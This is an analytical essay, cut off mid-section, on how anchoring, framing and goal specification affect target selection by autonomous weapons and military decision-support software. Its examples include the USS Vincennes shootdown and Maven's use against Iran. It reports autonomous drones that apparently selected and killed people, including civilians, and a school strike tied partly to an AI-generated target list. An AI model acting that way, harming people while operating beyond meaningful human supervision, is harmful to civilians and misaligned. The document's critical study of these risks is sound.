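# Cognitive Biases and Goal Specification in Autonomous Weapon Decisions

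## How an autonomous weapon reaches a decision, and where bias enters

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Engineers and commanders choose which objects it should look for, what evidence it should weigh and how certain it must be before firing, and their errors of judgement can affect these choices. Psychologists call regular, predictable errors of judgement cognitive biases, and two of them are directly relevant to threat assessment. Anchoring means giving a first value or assessment too much weight and adjusting too little when later evidence arrives. A framing effect is a change of decision caused by describing the same facts and odds differently, for example as gains or as losses. Errors also arise in goal specification, which means turning what a commander wants into a formula or rule that software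 can follow.

Armed forces publish little about how their autonomous weapons perform in the field. Most of the public evidence comes from simulations, accident inquiries, software that advises commanders, and experiments on people. Findings from these settings may not hold for autonomous weapons.

### Weapons, decision support and the human role

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place these systems and autonomous weapons on the targeting cycle, in which a military sets its objectives, picks targets, carries out the attack and assesses the damage. Decision-support systems can help at almost any stage, but autonomous weapons work only during the attack. By then, people have made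 a general decision (this type of target, in this area, during these hours), and the weapon finds the particular object that fits it.

An autonomous weapon system that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Neither kind of system needs artificial intelligence. Some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons, and decision support can run on hand-written rules.

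Specialists describe the human role by where the person sits in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each engagement. A system with a human on the loop engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement, or nobody could intervene in time. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons both count as autonomous because neither needs human input to fire.

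Some weapons can switch between manual and automatic modes. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator launches the missile. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the selected target independently. Many warships carry rapid-fire guns that work similarly. An operator normally chooses which incoming missiles to shoot at, but switches to automatic when there are too many. The operator keeps an override switch, though its value depends on how much time there is to use it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command than on anything intrinsic to the system.

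### One aircraft, from radar echo to engagement

Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies towards a warship that relies on such a system. Real systems differ in detail and merge some steps, but the general sequence is as follows.

In detection, software picks out the radar echoes that stand out from background noise and joins successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and heading. In classification, the software compares the track with stored descriptions of airliners, fighters, missiles and friendly aircraft, and may also use the aircraft's transponder reply or known civilian air routes. It then assigns the track a label with a probability.

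Threat scoring combines the label with speed, heading and distance, because a fighter flying away is less dangerous than one that will arrive in two minutes. The software then ranks the aircraft against every other contact, because the ship has a limited number of missiles and the crew has limited attention. Next, it compares the estimated probability that the aircraft is hostile with the engagement threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, an autonomous weapon system fires, while a decision-support system shows a person a recommendation to attack.

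Bias can enter before the aircraft appears, when people set the threshold at 70 percent instead of 90 or judge how bad missing an attacker is compared with destroying an airliner. Each of these choices decides a whole class of cases in advance.

Bias can also enter through prior assumptions and data. Suppose the radar and transponder evidence is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is civilian. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the prior odds by four. If the designers assumed that one unidentified aircraft in ten is hostile, odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. If they assumed one in two, odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, the same evidence leads the system to attack only under the second assumption.

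Bias can also enter through the software's method of reasoning. The software may keep an early label too long, or count two readings from one faulty sensor as independent confirmation. If a person reads the output, they usually see a coloured symbol, a number and a place in a list, with little indication of how uncertain the underlying assessment is. A ranked list also steers attention, so an operator may never examine the contact in twentieth place.

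### The experiments behind anchoring and framing

In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the arbitrary number.

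People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. Threat assessment is more like this experiment than the wheel of fortune, because the first judgement usually comes from a partial reading of real evidence. This also makes anchoring harder to diagnose, since a first radar reading carries information and relying on it is an error only when it is given more weight than it deserves.

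Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the classic demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. The expected number of survivors was 200 under both programmes. Among 152 respondents, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

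Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to how people value outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure rescue looks better than the gamble. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the sure loss looks worse than the gamble. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes a certain gain more attractive and a certain loss more distressing. If a contact must be either hostile or civilian, "90 percent likely hostile" and "10 percent likely civilian" could be frames of this kind for an officer at a console.

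Another problem in the 1981 paper fits a multi-step decision even more closely. Participants considered a two-stage game that had a 75 percent chance of ending at the first stage. Asked in advance what they would choose if they reached the second, 74 percent preferred a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $45. A different group was offered the same overall odds in a single step, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and only 42 percent chose the $30. People had evaluated the second stage as though they had already reached it. An officer reading a strike recommendation is at the end of a similar chain, and the same habit would lead that officer to treat a doubtful classification as settled.

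Both biases have survived large replications. Klein et al. (2014) tested 6,344 people in 36 samples. The disease problem produced an effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study; researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Anchoring effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 in an earlier study of the same questions, although these questions concerned quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and used no wheel. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that the disease result comes from the wording, since readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem in *Exactly* to test that objection and found that the effect persisted with precise wording.

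None of these respondents was deciding whether to shoot, but the results still cast doubt on the idea that soldiers perceive accurately and reason calmly. Heller (2023) thinks most criticism of autonomous weapons implicitly compares them with such an ideal soldier. Heller expects these weapons eventually to comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do, partly because machines would avoid the distortions of human judgement. Whether they would avoid them depends on the kind of bias.

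Much writing on military AI instead uses "bias" to mean a skew in the data or assumptions from which a system learns. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a region where migrant workers commonly use them. A system may also mistake armed men at a hunt or a festival for fighters, or fail to detect people in wheelchairs because its training images contained too few of them. Data bias affects which people and objects the system gets wrong, whereas anchoring and framing shift a judgement according to the order or description of the evidence, and can occur even with perfectly representative data. The two kinds of bias can compound each other. For example, a skewed dataset may produce a false first label, on which an operator then anchors.

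### In what sense a machine can have a cognitive bias

An autonomous weapon can reproduce human cognitive biases even though its software doesn't take the mental shortcuts to which Tversky and Kahneman traced them. Suppose an intelligence officer anchors on an early report that a district shelters fighters, and enters a high prior probability that each resident is a fighter. Even if the software applies Bayes' rule correctly, the officer's bias will affect its assessment of every resident.

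Software can also behave as if anchored without any human cause. Many tracking programs smooth noisy readings by mixing each new value with the old estimate. Suppose a program gives 90 percent of the weight to the old estimate and 10 percent to the new reading. If the hostility score starts at 0.9 because of one alarming reading, and every later reading is 0.2, the score is still 0.61 after five updates. Had it started at 0.1, the same five readings would have left it at 0.14. The pattern resembles the wheel of fortune experiment, but it comes from the weight on the old estimate, which an engineer can change. Whether it is an error again depends on how reliable the first reading was. Language models are a less clear case, since they learn from human text and could pick up human patterns from it.

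Finally, a machine can induce a bias in its user. Even a sound recommendation may anchor the person who reads it, who may then discount contrary evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the general form, automation bias, as relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. They contrast it with algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice even when it deserves trust. Where a bias enters matters in practice, because reviewing the officer's assumptions will not repair a badly tuned filter, and retuning the filter will not help an operator who trusts the screen too much.

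In *Decision Making in Killer Robots Is Not Bias Free*, Limata (2023) argues that systematic biases can occur along each of the dimensions of autonomy that the defence analyst Paul Scharre set out in his 2018 book *Army of None*: the tasks a machine performs automatically, its relationship with the human user, and the sophistication of its decision-making. Limata also argues that militaries need to know how to compensate for these biases before deployment.

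Applied to the approaching aircraft, the map shows that bias enters at different points as autonomy increases. If only detection is automated, a person can still question the label, but if engagement is automated too, a wrong label leads to an attack. Removing the operator eliminates automation bias at the console, but also the chance that the operator catches the error. Others can read the designer's assumptions in a simple rule, but a learned model may spread them across millions of parameters.

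### What is in use in late 2026

The best-documented system, Maven Smart System, is a decision-support tool that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it combines satellite and drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds. In one US command, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, compares strike options ranked by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

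Maven has played a large part in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, confirmed the use of AI tools and insisted that humans always make the final decision to engage.

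Those figures measure speed, and there is little public evidence about the quality of the decisions. When Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss it. CSIS asserts that the system speeds decisions without loss of rigour, but much of CSIS's description draws on official demonstrations and Palantir documents. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. AI's role in the worst known error of the Iran campaign, a US strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, is unclear. According to a preliminary military assessment described by Klare, outdated maps did not show that the building was a school, and it was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that the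 likely cause was human error, not new technology.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, without addressing whether more strikes bring victory. If so, part of the problem lies in the goal and would remain even if operators made no mistakes.

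Weapons that select their own targets are rarer, and the evidence about them is weaker. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before the article appeared, and a drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) also describes the Zaporizhzhia drone as having chosen its own target. The Bakhmut account rests on a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the chosen area to die. By his account, people chose the area and launched the drones, and software selected the soldiers within it.

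## Anchoring and framing in threat assessment

A warship's crew learns about an approaching aircraft piece by piece. Radar gives its position and speed, a transponder reply may follow, and then the aircraft answers a radio call or stays silent. With each piece, a person or program has to revise the estimate of how likely the aircraft is to be hostile, and anchoring makes these revisions too small.

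### Why the order of evidence should not matter

With several cues, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that an aircraft is hostile by each cue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue is from a hostile aircraft than from a civilian one. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the aircraft is hostile. The order of the cues does not affect the result, because a product is the same in any order, as long as the cues are independent, meaning that one cue does not help predict another once it is known whether the aircraft is hostile or civilian.

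Suppose the prior odds that an aircraft is hostile are even. The aircraft took off from an airfield that fighters use (likelihood ratio 4), it is climbing (1/2), and it is inside a civilian air corridor (1/2). The updated odds are 1 × 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1, a 50 percent chance of hostility.

Suppose an officer takes the first cue at full value and gives each later cue half weight, which means raising its ratio to the power 0.5. In the order just given, the odds are 4 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 2, or 67 percent. In the reverse order, they are 1/2 × 0.71 × 2 = 0.71, or 41 percent. If the ship fires when the probability is above 60 percent, the same three cues lead to an attack only in the first order.

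An officer who gave all three cues half weight would still arrive at 50 percent in either order. Psychologists call that general under-reaction conservatism. An order effect requires unequal weights, and different patterns of unequal weight produce different effects:

| How the officer weighs the cues | Alarming cue first | Alarming cue last |
|---|---|---|
| All at full weight (Bayes' rule) | 50% | 50% |
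| First at full weight, later ones at half | 67% | 41% |
| Last at full weight, earlier ones at half | 41% | 67% |
| Half weight for any cue that contradicts the current belief | 67% | 33% |

Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early evidence dominates and a recency effect when late evidence dominates. The bottom row of the table shows a form of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. This form also produces a primacy effect, because the first cue determines which later cues count as contradictions.

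Cues sometimes deserve unequal weights. An aircraft can turn, so an hour-old report of its course may no longer be true. If the alarming first cue deserved only half weight for this reason, the correct estimate would be 33 percent, and the officer who anchored on it and estimated 67 percent would be further off than if the cues deserved equal weight.

### How software repeats the error

A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly does not favour early cues, but an overconfident prior can have much the same effect. If an officer enters a prior of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, the three cues above do not change it, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 1. It would take five successive cues with a ratio of 1/2 to bring the estimate below 50 percent, compared with one if the officer had started from even odds. If the officer enters 100 percent, no evidence can change the result, because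 the rule multiplies a zero chance of "civilian" by whatever comes next.

Labels can have the same effect even with a sensible prior. Suppose the program labels a track "hostile" once the estimate passes 75 percent and never revises the label. If the alarming cue comes first, the estimate rises to 80 percent and the track stays labeled hostile, although the full evidence supports only 50 percent. If the alarming cue comes last, the estimate goes from 33 to 20 to 50 percent and the program never applies the label. Every calculation is correct, but the order of the cues matters because the program commits to a label before it has all the evidence. A system that fires as soon as its estimate crosses the engagement threshold has the same weakness, and nobody can reverse its decision afterwards.

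The Indian officer Kodilkar argues more broadly in *Human Biases and Errors* that a model's training data can anchor it. In Kodilkar's example, 100 data points suggest that destroying a position takes 300 artillery rounds, and 100 later points suggest 500. Kodilkar expects the model to have difficulty moving to the average of 400. Whether it does depends on how engineers update it. A model refit to all 200 points, or one that keeps a running average, will reach 400. A model that moves a tenth of the way towards each new point will end up at almost exactly 500, which is recency bias rather than anchoring. More plausibly, Kodilkar warns that a few heavily weighted factors can dominate a system's output, and that the system will then adapt slowly when the relative importance of those factors changes in the field.

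### Analysts who keep their first assessment

*The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* (Wickens, Ketels and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation of military intelligence gathering in which participants received seven cues about an enemy threat, one after another, and combined them into a judgement. The early cues had too much influence. This was a serious error because the situation was changing and the oldest cues were the most likely to be out of date. In a second experiment, instructions that stressed the age of the information helped participants weight the most recent cues better but did not eliminate anchoring.

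Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) studied Army tactical intelligence analysts working in teams of two. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) summarise the design in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. Each team read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The teams then received three rounds of reports. Each round had 15 items, of which three supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. After each round, the analysts gave their choice and confidence again. At the end, they rated all 45 items from −2 (strongly against their preferred route) to +2 (strongly for it).

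The evidence was balanced and gave no reason to prefer one leading route over the other. Yet the teams' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had picked at the start. The analysts usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones, often treated them as neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

Part of that rise could have been rational. If a team began at 60 percent for one leading route, 30 for the other and 10 for the third, it might reasonably have ruled out the third after reading reports that favoured the two leaders, which would leave 67 and 33. But balanced evidence cannot justify a larger rise, and the uneven ratings of individual reports are harder to excuse.

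Cheikes and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, tried to reproduce the result with a longer problem. Their 24 participants, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, studied the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They divided 100 points among three explanations: that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, or that a sailor had planted a device. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The experimenters presented evidence for the ramming and sabotage theories early and evidence against them later, so that friction became the best-supported explanation only at the end.

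Half the participants used a structured method meant to reduce bias. Among the other 12, average confidence in the ramming theory rose from 38 points after the first round to 43 after the last, while confidence in the friction theory fell from 30 to 29. Cheikes and colleagues call this weak evidence of anchoring. Participants disagreed with the experimenters about how strong the items of evidence were, and their confidence scores varied widely. The experimenters' ratings also favored friction only slightly.

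The evidence for biased weighting was clearer. The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next round's evidence in its favour, with a combined correlation of 0.31. Only 14 of 984 ratings treated evidence for an explanation as evidence against it, or the reverse. When Cheikes and colleagues removed those 14, the correlation rose to 0.39. It was 0.23 among participants with analytical experience and 0.47 among the rest, so the bias was weaker among experienced participants but still present.

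An existing attitude could also produce this kind of correlation. Somebody who distrusts the Navy's expert witnesses, for example, will doubt the explanation they support at the start and discount their evidence later, even if the early doubt doesn't cause the later discounting. To rule this out, experimenters would have to give different people the same items in different orders.

Anchors can also come from an organisation's rules. Researchers at the Swedish Defence University studied a military intelligence institution whose rules tell analysts to begin from the most recent assessment of an area or threat. The earlier assessment affected both the new threat rating and the written text, and officers were reluctant to lower an earlier rating.

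Reluctance to lower a threat rating is more dangerous than ordinary anchoring, which slows both increases and decreases. If a rating rises after an alarming report but does not fall when the report proves false, errors accumulate toward overestimating the threat. A decision-support system that uses the previous rating as its prior would carry these errors forward, and the next analyst might mistake its output for independent support for the old rating.

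An opponent can exploit the same habit by supplying the anchor. Kodilkar's example is Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944, which reinforced the German belief that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. German commanders did not reorient their forces despite intelligence to the contrary. They may have been anchored, or they may have drawn a reasonable inference from false evidence that the Allies had worked hard to make persuasive. Either way, the first cue may deserve the least weight, because an opponent may have planted it.

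### When the latest evidence wins

Other experiments found the opposite pattern. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested 40 undergraduates on a Navy radar simulator. As an unknown aircraft approached the ship, the student could check whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it identified itself as a commercial flight when challenged by radio. One favourable answer alone meant an 80 percent chance that the aircraft was friendly. Two favourable answers meant 94 percent, and one favourable and one unfavourable answer meant 50 percent, in either order.

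Half the students always received the route information first, and half always received the radio reply first. They classified 50 aircraft and learned after each one whether they had been right. When an aircraft was off the route but identified itself as commercial, students who heard the radio reply last judged it friendly more often than students who saw the route last. When an aircraft was on the route but silent, the difference was in the same direction but too small to be statistically reliable.

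After the 50 trials, the students rated an aircraft that was off the route and claimed to be commercial. The final cue again had a strong, dominant effect on their ratings, even though they had by then learned most of the underlying frequencies. Later experiments with a tactical task suggest that this recency effect fades with further training, so it may be partly a beginner's error.

Zhang and colleagues had expected recency because of a model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, which, confusingly, is a model of anchoring and adjustment. The anchor is the current belief, and the size of each adjustment depends on how far the belief has room to move. Evidence against a belief removes a share of it, and evidence in favour closes a share of the gap to certainty. If that share is 60 percent and the starting belief that an aircraft is hostile is 50 percent,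 a hostile cue raises the belief to 80 percent and a civilian cue then cuts it to 32. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 20 percent and then climbs to 68. The last cue has more influence because the earlier cue has given the belief more room to move in the opposite direction. An "anchoring" process can therefore produce either kind of order effect, so a designer cannot predict the direction of people's errors just from knowing that they adjust from an anchor.

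Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports that experienced Patriot air-defence officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order, whether they worked alone or in two-person teams. They gave more weight to early evidence when they could explain the latest item away, and to late evidence when they could not. An officer who already suspects an attack can dismiss a radio reply as a lie, but will find it harder to dismiss a radar track that shows the aircraft turning for home.

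The amount of evidence may also matter. Cheikes and colleagues point out that most experiments showing recency used very few items, while their study used 60 and the Army study used 45. With dozens of ambiguous reports, an analyst has time to build a story and many chances to fit later reports into it. However, the simulation by Wickens and colleagues produced primacy with only seven cues, so the number of cues cannot be the whole explanation. A system designer who corrects for one order effect can make the other worse. For example, a display that emphasises the latest reading would help the analysts in that simulation but mislead the students at the radar screen.

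### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, had only minutes to decide. Bandar Abbas airport served both airliners and Iranian military aircraft, and American ships had received warnings about F-14 fighters there.

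The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and operators' consoles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. But one operator announced a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, and others began to call the aircraft an F-14. A sailor checked the airline schedule and missed the flight, which had left late. Shortly before the launch, men at the consoles reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

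The inquiry suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led crew members to unconsciously distort data to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". On this account, the F-14 report was the anchor for how the crew interpreted later evidence.

Other explanations rely less on psychology. The inquiry thought that the military code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner had moved away. Later analysts proposed that the reported descent came from a mix-up of track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

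The display also made errors harder to notice. The large screens showed the contact's position but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides and had judged the aircraft not to be a threat, later blamed the cruiser's aggressive conduct.

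Evidence from the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress, which grew out of the incident, supports the idea of a track-number mix-up. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, ran ten teams through simulated air-defence scenarios in the Persian Gulf. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one, both when passing information and when issuing orders. Observers counted 148 errors across the trials. In 33 cases a team lost the overall tactical picture, and in 21 it failed to act on something a member had communicated. Many teams also neglected ways of getting better evidence. Only one, for instance, tried turning the ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would change course to follow it.

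These trials show that trained crews make this mistake without any special expectation of an F-14, though they do not establish what happened in 1988. Both explanations could also be true. A wrong track number could have produced the report of a descent, and a crew that already believed the aircraft was an F-14 would have had little reason to question it. Investigators working from recordings and memories cannot measure how much each contributed, so the Vincennes incident is weaker evidence for anchoring than its fame suggests.

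### How a label frames the evidence

The crew of the Vincennes classified the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had taken off from Bandar Abbas. The label added nothing to the radar data, but it changed how the crew interpreted later evidence. Once a contact is marked "assumed enemy", a crew looks for a reason not to fire, rather than for a reason to fire as it would if the contact were marked only "unknown".

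Missing evidence is especially open to this kind of framing. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Calling that silence a refusal to respond makes it sound hostile, but some of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner's crew could not receive. If nine in ten attackers and six in ten airliners would stay silent, silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise the estimated probability that the aircraft is an attacker from 50 percent to 60 percent.

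Gain and loss frames are harder to apply to air defence than to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, because a captain has no certain option. Firing risks killing civilians, and holding fire risks the crew. Which choice feels like the gamble depends on which loss the captain has in mind, and that can depend on recent events. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark did not defend itself. A year later, American captains in the Gulf had this vivid example of what could happen if they held fire.

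Framing affects choices in simulated command tasks. In one computer simulation, experimenters assigned 70 individuals and 41 four-person teams to a gain or loss frame, and the frame changed how much risk they took. But this result does not show whether the term "assumed enemy" makes naval crews fire too readily, because a preference for risk could mean either firing or waiting.

### Whether human bias favours autonomous weapons

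Heller is confident in autonomous weapons partly because of such evidence. Heller argues that soldiers under pressure rely almost entirely on fast, intuitive judgement, which errs in predictable ways and gets worse with fear and fatigue. Machines have neither, and much of what the law of war demands, such as recognising a combatant or a surrender, is close to the object recognition they already do well.

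Some of Heller's strongest evidence concerns the decision to shoot. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people brief images of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and asked them to decide quickly whether to fire. Participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They required less certainty before shooting when the man was Black, though they were no worse at telling a gun from a phone. Kevin Fleming and colleagues found that American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

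Heller also describes how a soldier who has survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under civilian robes will tend to overestimate the danger from the next man in robes. This is availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the earlier arithmetic, the ambush raises the soldier's prior, while the Correll experiments show a lowered threshold. Software could hold both the prior and the threshold constant from one person to the next.

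But somebody has to choose the values. Heller concedes this in answering a different objection, that machines should not decide to kill. Heller argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules rather than make decisions, and that people make the decision when they determine what kinds of person and object the weapon will attack. If so, those people's biases affect the rules. A designer who remembers the Stark may set the prior too high, just as a captain might. Kodilkar likewise warns that programmers' cognitive biases can affect a military system's output.

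Heller's side can fairly reply that designers work without anyone shooting at them, and that colleagues can review a written prior but not a frightened soldier's instinct. Engineers can also replay the same evidence in every order and see whether the software's answer changes. But a mistake that survives the review will recur in every weapon that runs the software, because each copy makes the same judgement from the same data. By contrast, if 100 crews face the same unusual airliner, some may misread it and others, like the captain of the Sides, may not.

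The experiments that Heller cites show that people fall short of the ideal soldier, but the conclusion requires comparing people with an actual weapon on the same contacts, which the experiments do not do. The Vincennes case suggests how such a comparison might turn out. A program that read altitude directly from the Aegis track would not have reported a climbing airliner as descending, but it might still have fired. If its designers had translated "assumed enemy" into a prior of 95 percent, a correct report of the climb, with the likelihood ratio of 1/2 used above, would have lowered the estimate only to 90 percent.

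## Machine recommendations as starting points for human judgment

A decision-support system with the same prior would recommend that an officer attack the climbing airliner instead of firing at it itself. It would show "90 percent" beside the recommendation, and the officer might anchor on that number. But moving a long way towards a good adviser's opinion is not a mistake, so measuring automation bias requires some idea of how much reliance was warranted.

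### Anchoring or reasonable deference

If an officer knows how accurate a system is, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much its report should change the officer's estimate. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, and the system then reports that it is. If the system is right 85 percent of the time, for hostile and civilian aircraft alike, it is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to report a hostile aircraft as hostile as it is a civilian one. The officer's estimate should rise to 71 percent. If the system is right only 58 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 37 percent. An officer who goes to 71 percent in both cases is relying too much on the less accurate system.

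The calculation also assumes that the system has evidence the officer lacks. If both used the same radar track, the system's report partly repeats what the officer already knows and should change the estimate less.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that researchers have been too quick to call deference a bias. Collins's main example is a pair of experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI model's prediction. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 training examples to match that figure. They then reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 test cases, which lowered its actual accuracy to 58 percent. When workers followed the reversed predictions, Rastogi and colleagues called it anchoring. Collins replies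 that the workers reasonably expected the model to be accurate, because the experimenters had told them it was and shown them supporting evidence.

In the second experiment, people working alone did better than assisted people when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. Rastogi and colleagues tried several ways of giving workers more time or more information about the model's confidence. Collins interprets the results as showing that whatever made workers less likely to follow bad predictions also made them less likely to follow good ones, and that overall accuracy hardly changed.

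Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake, departing too far from the machine's advice. A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In statistical prediction, the AI is usually better alone, so people would have gained by staying closer to its answer. This argument is weaker for targeting, where outsiders have little evidence that the machine's judgments are better than a person's.

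An experiment could separate anchoring from deference by showing some participants the machine's recommendation before the other evidence and others the recommendation afterwards. Only anchoring would keep the first group's answers closer to the recommendation. Asking for a probability would also help, because researchers could not tell from a yes-or-no answer whether someone adjusted too little from the recommendation or, as Collins suggests, simply accepted it because they had no clear reason not to.

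### Errors of commission and omission

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error caused by over-reliance on automation. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, for example by firing at an airliner that the display marks as hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Their example of omission is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, died. An air-defence crew that attends only to contacts flagged by its software could miss an attacker in the same way.

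When a machine recommends a wrong target, a trusting operator in the loop approves it, while a trusting operator on the loop fails to override it, which is closer to an omission. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. An operator may therefore find it easier to let a doubtful engagement proceed than to order one.

### The West Point experiment

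Horowitz and Kahn, two of the researchers on the West Point study, had earlier given an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. The results broadly followed this pattern, although those who knew least were only slightly averse to AI. The result for those who knew most is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly, so a high score depended mostly on self-reported familiarity and experience.

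Kahn and colleagues repeated the task at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets, of whom 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

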